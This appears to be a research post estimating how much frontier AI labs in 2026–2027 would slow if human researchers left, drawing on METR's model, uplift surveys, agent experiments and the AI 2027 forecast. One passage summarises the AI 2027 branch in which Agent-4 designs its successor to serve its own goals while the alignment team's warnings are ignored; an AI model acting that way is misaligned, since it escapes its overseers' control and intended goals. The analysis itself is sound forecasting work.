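How far labour outgrows compute depends on how fast automation comes. In METR's simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, compute grows about as fast as effective labour, so the ratio between them stays roughly where it is now and the labour exponent hardly changes. Losing most of its researchers would then slow a lab at 99% automation about as much as it would slow the same lab today. In the faster simulations, effective labour grows much faster than compute. So if σ is below 1, a lab could most easily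 spare its researchers in the scenarios where automation arrives soonest.

### If nobody stays

In METR's model, setting human labor (L) to zero stops research completely, whether automation is at 50% or 99.9%, because some tasks always require people. A lab in this model therefore never reaches adequacy.

The equations give strange results just before that point. With an exponent of 0.2, a lab of 1,000 that kept a single researcher would still run at 25% of its old pace, then stop entirely if that person left. At today's levels of automation, that one person would be doing at least half of all the tasks at a frontier lab. A power law fitted to ordinary changes in staffing is unreliable for changes that large, and applying it even to the tenfold cut in the test case is questionable.

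The sharp line between tasks that AI can and can't do is unrealistic too. An AI that isn't good enough to take over a task may still do it badly, slowly, or well on one attempt in five. METR counts all of this work as zero when no person is there.

Suppose instead that the AIs can do some of the remaining work by themselves. Let k be their combined output on the remaining tasks, as a multiple of what the whole human staff now produces on them. At k = 0.5, the AIs alone would get half as much done there as the people do. If the two outputs add up, the lab has 1 + k before the departures and 0.1 + k afterwards:

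removal loss = 1 − ((0.1 + k) / (1 + k))^a

If everyone leaves, the 0.1 disappears. With Cobb-Douglas again, the results are:

| AIs' output on the remaining tasks (k) | 90% leave, exponent 0.1 | 90% leave, exponent 0.2 | 90% leave, exponent 0.35 | Everyone leaves, exponent 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (METR's assumption) | 21% | 37% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 29% | 45% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 24% | 38% | 30% |
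| 0.5 | 9% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| 1 | 6% | 11% | 19% | 13% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 9% | 6% |

Even a little AI ability on the hardest tasks greatly reduces the loss for a lab with no people. At k = 0.1 the lab loses 38% of its pace, whereas under METR's assumption it would lose all of it. In the test case the loss falls more gradually, reaching 25% at a k of about 0.18 if the exponent is 0.2, or about 0.61 if it is 0.35. Meeting Greenblatt's 5% standard would take a much higher k. The AIs would have to produce about three times as much as the staff on the tasks where people are still most needed, or five to six times as much at the higher exponent.

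Simple addition overstates what the AIs contribute, as Tadepalli's example of Alec Radford and the students suggests. A thousand weak attempts may well be worth one strong one in debugging, because the lab can check which attempt worked, but they may be worth very little in deciding what goes into the next big training run. So k has to reflect what the lab would get done on those tasks with no people involved, which can't be estimated by counting how many copies the lab can run.

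If the AIs' ability on the remaining tasks stays the same, k can fall as the automation fraction rises, because the lab's people are spread over fewer tasks. If the lab of 1,000 people has 100 equally large tasks, 50% automation leaves 20 people on each of the remaining 50. If the AIs can do the work of five people on each of those, k is 0.25, and with an exponent of 0.2 the test case costs the lab 22% of its pace. At 99% automation, all 1,000 people are on the last task. If the AIs can still do the work of five people there, k is 0.005 and the loss is 36%. To pass the 25% test, they would have to do the work of 180 people.

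An AI that has mastered 99 of the tasks would presumably be much better at the hundredth than today's AI is, so k could still rise along the way. But the last task could also be last because AI has made so little progress on it. A forecast of 99% automation in 2032 is compatible with either case, and the removal loss depends on which is true and on the labour exponent.

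## How dependent on people were the labs in 2026?

The removal loss depends partly on how much a lab's AIs would get done on the hardest tasks without people. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 are of uplift instead, which shows what a lab would lose without its AIs. There is less evidence about what AIs can do with little or no human help.

### How much faster AI made people

The best-controlled evidence comes from outside the labs. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) asked 57 experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. In METR's earlier study, which used the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. This time, the ten developers from the earlier study took 18% less time with AI (an uplift of 1.2), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (an uplift of 1.04). Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

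METR thinks the true uplift is probably higher. Many developers were no longer willing to work without AI for $50 an hour, so the study missed some of the keenest AI users. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, makes deliberately generous assumptions about such selection effects and still estimates a speedup of only 20%.

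People report much larger gains in surveys. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, they gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times. A researcher might use AI to build in an hour an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but if the project hardly needed a dashboard, the time saved greatly overstates the benefit.

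Even the answers about value may be too high. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

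Anthropic's staff gave the highest estimates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a March poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, whose median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. The company expects the real gain was somewhat lower. Seven months before the poll, an Anthropic staff survey had put coding uplift at 1.25. Exaggeration by a constant factor wouldn't explain the rise, so there was probably a real increase. Its size is much less certain, since METR notes that two of Anthropic's earlier surveys, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each.

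### From eight times the code to research output

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. It calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

In July, Kwa tried to work out how much more research this code represents. His basic formula is

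researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output per person. He assumes that AI speeds up only coding. The 50% figure is roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. With 30% the formula gives 1.9, and with 70% it gives 4.3.

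Estimated researcher uplift depends very little on how well code can substitute for other research work. It stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across most of the plausible range. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time out of coding and into whatever is holding them back. They would then produce eight times the code only if AI had made coding more than 20 times faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so coding only needs to be about 4 or 5 times faster to produce the same amount. The range is this narrow partly by luck, because the effects nearly cancel when code output has grown about 7.4-fold.

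The calculation is also evidence against the strict form of Amdahl's law that METR's timelines model uses. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, researchers could use at most twice as much code, even if writing it took no time. An eightfold increase means either that the proportions are flexible or that people are producing a lot of code that research doesn't need.

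Unneeded code is also the main threat to Kwa's estimate. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking 1.83 as a central value, Kwa reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. He then allows for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, and gets a researcher uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His METR colleague Nate Rush, who is more sceptical, suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that around half of it might have very little value, which would leave perhaps 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's basic formula would turn that into an uplift of 1.6. Kwa still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate for the uplift, but I think his doubts and Rush's justify a range that starts well below 2.

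Epoch AI looked for the same effect at OpenAI, in the public repository for its coding agent, Codex. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write each accepted change without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimates for each day that each of 41 core contributors worked on the code. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these contributor-days totaled at least 24 hours of unassisted work, more than one person could do in a day without AI. A year earlier the share was 2%, but that was about two contributor-days out of 101. The share stayed near 1% in the second half of 2025 and then reached 5% in early 2026, when code output per person at Anthropic also jumped.

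The Codex figures are weak evidence on the size of the gain. The three models' estimates often differed, and for a typical change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. In the latest quarter, 75% of days were estimated at less than 12 hours of unassisted work, so days with the highest estimates are unusual even among core contributors.

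### What the whole lab would lose without AI

A lab's progress doesn't speed up in proportion to its researchers' productivity, because they share the same chips. In April 2026, Anthropic said in the Mythos Preview system card (quoted by Kwa) that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall progress. It said the acceleration was mostly in engineering and much less in research judgement. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind this claim, so it is hard to assess.

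The claim is compatible with Kwa's estimate. He borrows a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which a lab's pace rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. Researchers who are 2.83 times as productive then make the lab 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5. (The exponent of 0.55 is for making every researcher faster. The lower exponents in METR's model are for having more researchers, and those are the ones that matter when people leave.)

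An uplift converts into a loss as 1 − 1/uplift:

| Estimate | What it covers | Uplift | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment | Open-source developers' speed on single tasks | 1.04 to 1.2 | 4% to 18% |
| METR's survey | Value of technical workers' output | 1.4 to 2 | 29% to 50% |
| Kwa's basic formula | Output of Anthropic's researchers | 2.83 | 65% |
| Anthropic's poll | Output of its research staff, by their own estimate | 4 | 75% |
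| Kwa, using Greenblatt's rule | Anthropic's research pace | 1.77 | 44% |

Only the bottom row describes a whole lab's research pace and can therefore be compared with a removal loss. It covers only AI's help to staff, so the loss would be larger if the lab also lost the models it uses in training.

We can't tell from any row what would happen without the people, because the same uplift could come from AIs that stop whenever their user is away or from AIs that could run the project alone.

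### How much work AI did under supervision

Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring autonomy. It rates the company's AI R&D work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads" the task, doing most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was fully autonomous.

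Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The models may overrate Claude's work, or miss human work that was never written down, such as a conversation that changed the plan. I trust the direction of such a large rise more than the 26% figure.

Even if the ratings are exactly right, 26% isn't the share of research that would continue if everybody left, because a person prompted and supervised each of those tasks. METR's guess that AI had automated 25% to 50% of research tasks by January 2026 looks far too high next to Anthropic's figure of under 1% for February, unless METR's fraction measures labour saved. If AI does half the work on every task, it saves half the labour, but no task would get finished without a person. METR's guess is more plausible on this reading, but it is then of almost no help in judging whether a lab can run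 by itself.

OpenAI announced a similar milestone on 6 September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a workday to the total.

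OpenAI's data on interventions are more useful. Over six months, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. If all of those tasks needed the help, agents working alone would have completed fewer than half as many. Some interventions probably just saved time, so the drop could be smaller. But researchers also chose the tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

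OpenAI's researchers did come to rely less on colleagues in one small area, technical support. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Questions in a main technical support channel also declined, apparently because researchers were asking agents instead. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Labs may therefore already be able to spare some people who answer routine questions or carry out other people's plans, but that is a much smaller change than losing nine in ten staff across all jobs and skill levels.

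### What agents did when left alone

Agents work best without human help when the task comes with a score. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves.

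That result is impressive, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and it didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A lab would need somebody to notice that failure and decide how to respond.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research tasks that had no score. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for chips. It also had web access, but it couldn't look up the answer because the paper wasn't public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

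The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas had failed, and presented that as a finding. Each agent gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

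The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This seems to me the most important detail in the study for a lab with no people, because it suggests that more AI reviewers wouldn't help much if the agents can't turn a correct criticism into a better plan.

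Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the papers, so the failures are less likely to come from a quirk of one model or its tools. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, and the results could change quickly.

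Anthropic tested models' judgement on single decisions. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

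If those two rates hold generally, about two thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be detours for Claude's choice to beat the researcher's half the time. Most of Anthropic's researchers presumably take fewer detours than that, so replacing their judgement with Claude's would make the work worse, though Claude would be a valuable second opinion when they are stuck.

### Short of parity, perhaps near adequacy

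The labs of 2026 had almost certainly not reached parity. If AI makes a lab 1.77 times as fast, the people alone would work at 56% of its current pace. At parity, the AIs would have to match that with nobody to set goals, correct mistakes or abandon bad ideas. Even if AI made the lab four times as fast, which is more than Anthropic claims, the AIs alone would have to reach 25% of its current pace. The two failed papers and the number of interventions at OpenAI make it hard to believe that they could have reached either figure.

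Adequacy is a closer call, because it requires only some progress. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thinks labs haven't reached it, since she expects that agents left alone would bring research to a halt within weeks. But she isn't sure, because agents can already run for a long time, instruct subagents and leave notes for one another, and tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might push the frontier forward a little over years. She says labs seem very close to adequacy and that she wouldn't be totally shocked if they had already reached it.

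The two papers support Cotra's main guess, at least for research without a clear measure of success, because the agents kept working but made no progress. Research that does have a score gives some support to her doubts. Besides the supervision experiment, Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat expert humans at making small language models train more efficiently. A lab of agents that only made an existing training recipe more efficient might go on improving for some time. That could count as adequacy by Cotra's definition, although the lab would probably fall far behind its competitors.

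Sources disagree about how much of frontier research is like that. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that big new ideas are years apart. If so, agents could do more of a lab's work alone than the two papers suggest. But Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. Both are signs that human attention is scarce, and losing people would make it scarcer.

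A tenth of the staff remain in the test case, so the lab wouldn't stop. But if the AIs can do almost none of the remaining work alone, a lab in 2026 would still fail the lenient 25% test unless the labour exponent is at the very bottom of METR's range.

Better data on uplift wouldn't settle how dependent the labs were on people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track their researcher headcount, how researchers spend their time, and the share of R&D spending that goes to capital rather than labour. The spending share would help narrow down the labour exponent. To learn what the AIs can do alone, a lab could apply Kirgis and colleagues' study design to its own unfinished projects, using its newest model and a realistic amount of compute. It could forbid all human intervention for a month while the original team carried on separately.

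## What does AI 2027 imply about when researchers can be spared?

In AI 2027, a fictional lab called OpenBrain starts 2027 with every researcher managing a team of AIs and ends the year with no use for human researchers. One sentence of the scenario gives a removal loss for June. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the reasoning behind the later months in a companion forecast. They assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate how quickly the lab would then reach superintelligence.

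### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland use four milestones, starting with the superhuman coder (SC). A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has the SC's 30-fold advantages in numbers and speed, but it can do the best researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds an SAR by twice as much as an SAR exceeds the lab's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than the best professionals at every cognitive task.

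| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date, given an SC in March 2027 | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

Human-only time is how long the lab's people would need to reach the next milestone without help from the new AIs or extra compute. The two columns of dates differ slightly because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their forecast after settling the plot.

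AI 2027 combines several cases to estimate that getting from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take four years. It gives a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR or very close to one, since people have a poor record of guessing which skills AI will find hard. In another 25% of cases, the lab only has to build new training environments, which would take people about two years. In the remaining 60%, the missing skills require either much more compute to train or a scientific advance, such as learning from less data. Either would take about five years.

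The 19-year figure assumes diminishing returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the lab has built up ten years' worth of human research by the time an AI matches its median researcher, and that it needs five more to reach an SAR, a 1.5-fold increase in the total. The gap from an SAR to an SIAR is twice as large, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34.

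The multipliers are looser guesses. With very fast coding, the lab could briefly give all its chips to its best project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer of them (1.2 to 2) and test more in each one (1.1 to 1.5). Identical agents would share blind spots, which takes a little off. Together these give 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5. The same kind of breakdown for an SAR gave 417, which they found implausible, so they used surveys of researchers instead, which pointed to about 25. A method that overshoots about 17-fold at one milestone is a shaky basis for the number at the milestone before, and they say this is a reason to think 5 might be too high. They got the 250 by extending their survey's estimate of the value of research taste well beyond the best human.

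To get calendar dates, the simulation raises the multiplier exponentially from one milestone's value to the next as the research proceeds. If m₁ and m₂ are the two multipliers, this works out as

calendar time = human-only time × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

Work that would take humans alone four years takes 0.4 calendar years, a little under five months, if the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during that time. The 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to about four months, which gives the July 2027 date. The formula also gives the published medians for the next two steps, 0.3 and 0.16 years.

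These medians are very uncertain. The 80% range for the SAR runs from March 2027 to March 2028, and for ASI it runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a longer median of about six and a half months for the step from SC to SAR.

### What a lab would lose at each milestone

A lab with a superhuman coder (SC) could lose anyone whose only contribution was code without slowing down. But in Kokotajlo and Lifland's main case, "elite human scientists" still run the research by directing large teams of agents, so losing those scientists would slow the lab.

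We can't work out by how much from the multiplier of 5, because it leaves the human staff in place. Kokotajlo and Lifland also keep staff cuts from affecting it by fixing the workforce at the size it would have been if hiring had continued on trend. Otherwise, if a lab fired people whom AI had made obsolete, its pace with AI would hold steady while its hypothetical pace without AI collapsed, and the multiplier would "shoot up" although the AI hadn't changed.

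AI 2027 includes a guess that having 30 times as many researchers working in parallel would make research about 3 times as fast, with a range of 1.5 to 6. That corresponds to a labour exponent of 0.32 (0.12 to 0.53), near the top of METR's range. If the exponent is the same when a lab shrinks, losing nine researchers in ten would slow its research by 52% (24% to 70%), as long as the AIs couldn't do any of the remaining work alone. The guess was about adding researchers to a lab where compute was already scarce, so it may understate how much cutting them would slow research.

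An SC could probably do some of the remaining work, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to have the research taste of someone at the 25th percentile of the lab's staff, while Lifland and Jurkovic expect at least the 50th. Kokotajlo and Lifland also think that an AI equal to the lab's median researcher overall would arrive up to three months before the SC, because great coding makes up for mediocre taste. They add in a footnote that, without people to help with taste, an SC's labour would probably be worth more than a median researcher's but less than a 90th-percentile researcher's.

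The removal loss implied by that footnote depends on how one reads it. Suppose each agent is worth exactly one median researcher. Thirty times as many researchers would triple the pace, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey implies that a lab staffed entirely by median researchers would be 40% as fast as a real one. The agents alone would therefore be 1.2 times as fast as the people alone, just past parity. People and agents together are 5 times as fast as the people alone, so losing all the people would cut the lab's pace by 76%.

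If the agents have a median researcher's ability and also do everything, not only coding, 30 times as fast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the speed is worth another factor of 7. The agents alone would then reach a multiplier of 8.4, more than the 5 that people and agents are supposed to reach together, so the people would add nothing. With the same multiplier of 5, removing the people could therefore slow research by anything from zero to 76%.

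The answer is much clearer for the SAR. The lab has 30 times as many agents as researchers, each working 30 times as fast, so even if the people were as good as the agents, they would supply about 1/900 of the labour. Losing all of them would slow the lab by far less than 1%, which easily meets Greenblatt's 5% standard. People might still notice mistakes that every copy of the AI makes. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for such shared blind spots to cut an SAR lab's pace by anywhere from 5% to about 70%, but it isn't obvious that people could follow the research well enough to help.

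AI 2027 implies that a lab becomes able to spare its researchers at some point between developing a superhuman coder (SC) and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The median gap between the two is about four months, and there is a 10% chance that it lasts more than 11 months.

### OpenBrain's staff in 2027

The scenario describes what the people at OpenBrain do as the AIs improve. AI 2027 gives these details:

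| Month in 2027 | Progress multiplier | The human staff |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | Every researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March | 4 | AI does all the coding; the engineers stay to manage the agents |
| May | Not given | Some people leave over security rules, which is "only somewhat costly" |
| June | 10 | Most can't usefully contribute, but the best researchers still can |
| September | 50 | They "can barely follow along" |

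In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 but keeps its engineers, because managing the AI agents takes skills the agents lack. One of these is research taste, which has proved hard to train into the AI because research decisions take a long time to show results and there is less data to learn from.

The departures in May are a small version of the test case. OpenBrain sidelines or fires people who can't get a security clearance, such as some foreign nationals, and people who sympathise with AI safety concerns. None of them go because they are bad at their jobs, so the cuts should fall on strong and weak researchers alike. AI 2027 doesn't give the share of staff who leave, but it is probably far below nine in ten.

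June is the only month with a number. The best researchers still contribute some taste and planning, though the AIs often reply that they tested an idea three weeks ago and it didn't work. Of the human researchers as a group, the scenario says: "If you removed them completely, research would slow by 50%." There is no calculation behind the figure. (It doesn't come from the timelines model's halving rule either.)

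Taken at face value, AI 2027 implies that losing its staff would halve OpenBrain's pace, from 10 times the human-only pace to 5 times, even though most of the staff have nothing useful to do by then. The AIs alone would still be five times as fast as the people alone, so OpenBrain is far past parity between the two.

The test case keeps a tenth of the staff, so the loss is less than 50%. If the AIs' work on the remaining tasks adds to the people's, as in the earlier calculation with k, the loss is 34% with a labour exponent of 0.2 and 41% with an exponent of 0.35, so OpenBrain in June would fail the 25% test with either exponent.

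But those figures assume that everyone who leaves is equally useful, which is badly wrong by June. Some of the staff slow the work down by micromanaging their AIs, so the lab would speed up without them. OpenBrain might lose almost nothing if it could choose which tenth of its staff to keep, but it could lose nearly the full 50% if its best researchers quit together, even if most of the staff stayed.

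By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, and a single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person. The AIs now relate to the staff much as a company relates to its board of directors. The removal loss must be close to zero by then, so the lab passes the 25% test between June and September, three to six months after it gets its superhuman coder.

A removal loss of zero means only that research would go just as fast without the staff. In the branch of AI 2027 where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, the AI designs its successor to serve Agent-4's own goals. The lab's alignment team, which is supposed to make sure the AIs pursue the goals the company intended, grows suspicious and writes urgent memos, but the company ignores them. The team adds nothing to the pace of research, but its members are among the few people who could have noticed where the research was heading.

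### Does the slowest step limit the whole process?

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, objected to AI 2027's large multipliers. He imagines AI research as 200 activities. If AI is no help with ten of them, and those ten make up 1% of the work, research can't go more than 100 times faster, well short of 250 or 2,000. People would also be indispensable, because research would stop if nobody did those ten activities.

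Kokotajlo and Lifland answer Amdahl's law by saying that better experiments can compensate for slow steps. That doesn't help a lab that has lost the only people able to carry out a necessary step.

Ryan Greenblatt had a better reply, which Newman quotes in his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. Greenblatt reads each milestone as a claim about the AI's weakest important skill. An SAR has to beat human researchers at whatever task would otherwise slow research down, so by definition no such task remains. Newman accepted this and withdrew the objection, but said he might instead expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

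If, as seems right, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has no weak spots that matter, then a lab with one can obviously spare its human researchers. The main claim in AI 2027 is that the last weak spot disappears about four months after AI masters coding. An AI that beat the top researchers at 95% of their work wouldn't count as an SAR, and a lab that relied on it might still need people badly.

How long that situation lasts depends on how uneven AI's abilities are. Lifland expects them to be fairly even. In comments quoted by Newman, he argues that coding projects which take people months are like research in having vague goals and few checkable intermediate results, so an AI that can handle them will have learned most of the judgement that research needs. If he is right, scientists become dispensable soon after coders do. Newman still worries about the gap between AI's benchmark scores and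 its usefulness on messy real work.

The evidence from 2026 so far seems to fit Newman's view better than Lifland's. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research papers and then failed on judgement. But those agents were far from being superhuman coders (SCs), and Lifland's argument is about what an AI would have to learn on the way to becoming one, so two failed papers don't refute it.

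Newman also asked what "AI R&D" includes, mentioning evaluations, data sets and simulated training environments, perhaps built with help from experts in fields such as health care. Lifland replied that he meant everything researchers and engineers do to improve AI's research abilities, and that he would mostly treat data collection separately. A lab with an SAR might therefore be able to spare its whole research staff and still depend on doctors or lawyers to produce training data. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to make this less of a problem.

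A related doubt concerns the multiplier of 5. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* points out that automating 80% of an engineer's work wouldn't be nearly enough to make research 5 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute and data. With the labour exponent of 0.32, a fivefold gain from labour alone would take about 150 times the labour, which under Amdahl's law means automating more than 99% of the work.

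Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by having the coders save compute. Newman suggests that the AI could instead have better taste than the experts who now choose the experiments. A lab that got its fivefold speedup from saving compute would still need its scientists to decide what to run. If the speedup came from better taste, the AI would already be doing the scientists' most important job, and the lab could probably let many of them go.

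### How solid is March 2027?

Every date in the forecast depends on the SC arriving in March 2027, which Kokotajlo and Lifland assume. According to a forecaster's comment in *Comments on AI 2027*, all the scenario's authors considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was early 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic give their own medians, after allowing for factors outside their models, as 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. The FutureSearch forecasters' median was 2033. (AI Futures Project has revised its dates since.)

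The best-known criticism of the timelines model is by titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, who mainly objected to its assumption about how time horizons grow. One version of the model starts from an AI that can do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability and estimates when AI will reach the horizon an SC needs. Lifland's median estimate for that horizon is ten years of work. The horizon doubles every 4.5 months at first, and in 40% to 45% of the simulations, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

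That small change has a huge effect. The doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months, at the end of 2028, the horizon is infinite. It hardly matters how long a horizon the SC needs or where AI started:

| | With steady doubling | With accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
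| Extra time if the SC needs 100 years | 15 months | 2 months |
| Extra time if AI started at 15 seconds | 27 months | 4 months |

These figures leave out AI's help with research and the time needed to make the agents fast and cheap. In the accelerating runs, AI's current abilities have very little effect on the forecast. It depends almost entirely on whether one accepts the curve, and titotal thought the case for it was weak.

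Lifland and Jurkovic give reasons for it. The doubling time in METR's data had recently shortened, though on few data points. They also argue that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. By titotal's account, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and promised to change the write-up, but still disagreed about method. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic concede that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because the evidence is too thin to settle the matter by extrapolation.

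That month they also reported a bug in their code that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder (SC). The speedup multiplier rose from 1.1 to 8.5 over that period, and at the halfway point the code used 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The error moved the median SC date in one of their two models by about nine months.

None of this directly affects the four months between SC and SAR, which come from a separate calculation. Even the bug would make little difference there, since the two methods give 11.2 and 10.8 halfway between multipliers of 5 and 25. If the SC comes later than March 2027, one could move the SAR date later by the same amount.

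The four-month gap between the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is probably too short for an SC that arrives later, because it depends partly on the early date. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that most obstacles that could prevent an SAR in 2027 would also prevent an SC in 2027. If the SC does arrive that early, the obstacles must be few, and the SAR should follow quickly. An SC that arrived in 2031 would be much weaker evidence of an easy path. The lab would have more compute by then, which would help, but it could also need its scientists for much longer than four months after its coders became dispensable.

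## What does the AI Futures Model imply about when researchers can be spared?

AI 2027's companion forecast relies on a guess about how much a superhuman coder would speed up research, so losing all the people at that point could reduce a lab's pace by anywhere from zero to 76%. The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, calculates the speedup from coding labour, research taste and compute. Removing the coders or the researchers from its equations therefore shows how much slower the lab would get. The losses below come from running those equations with the group's median settings and are not the group's own forecasts.

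### From coding tasks to research pace

Kwa summarised the equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). They start with a single coding task, where the work of people and AIs adds up:

labour on a task = human coders on it + AI efficiency × compute given to it

AI efficiency on a task is zero until effective compute reaches the level the task requires, then rises as a power of effective compute. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, as in METR's model, but here it reaches 100% because AI Futures Project thinks it unrealistic that people would stay better than AI at some important coding task forever. Once AI can do every coding task, a lab in this model can continue coding without human coders.

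The lab spreads its coders and its coding compute across tasks in the most productive way, and the tasks combine like this:

coding labour = (average over all tasks of (labour on the task)^−2)^(−1/2)

This is the CES formula with r = −2, so the elasticity of substitution is one third. Suppose a lab doubles the labour on half of its tasks and leaves the rest unchanged. The average of 2^−2 and 1 is 0.625, and raising that to the power −1/2 gives 1.26, so coding labour rises to 1.26 times its old level, rather than the 1.5 times that a simple average would give. Even unlimited labour on half the tasks would raise it to only 1.41 times its old level, unless the lab also moved people to the other half.

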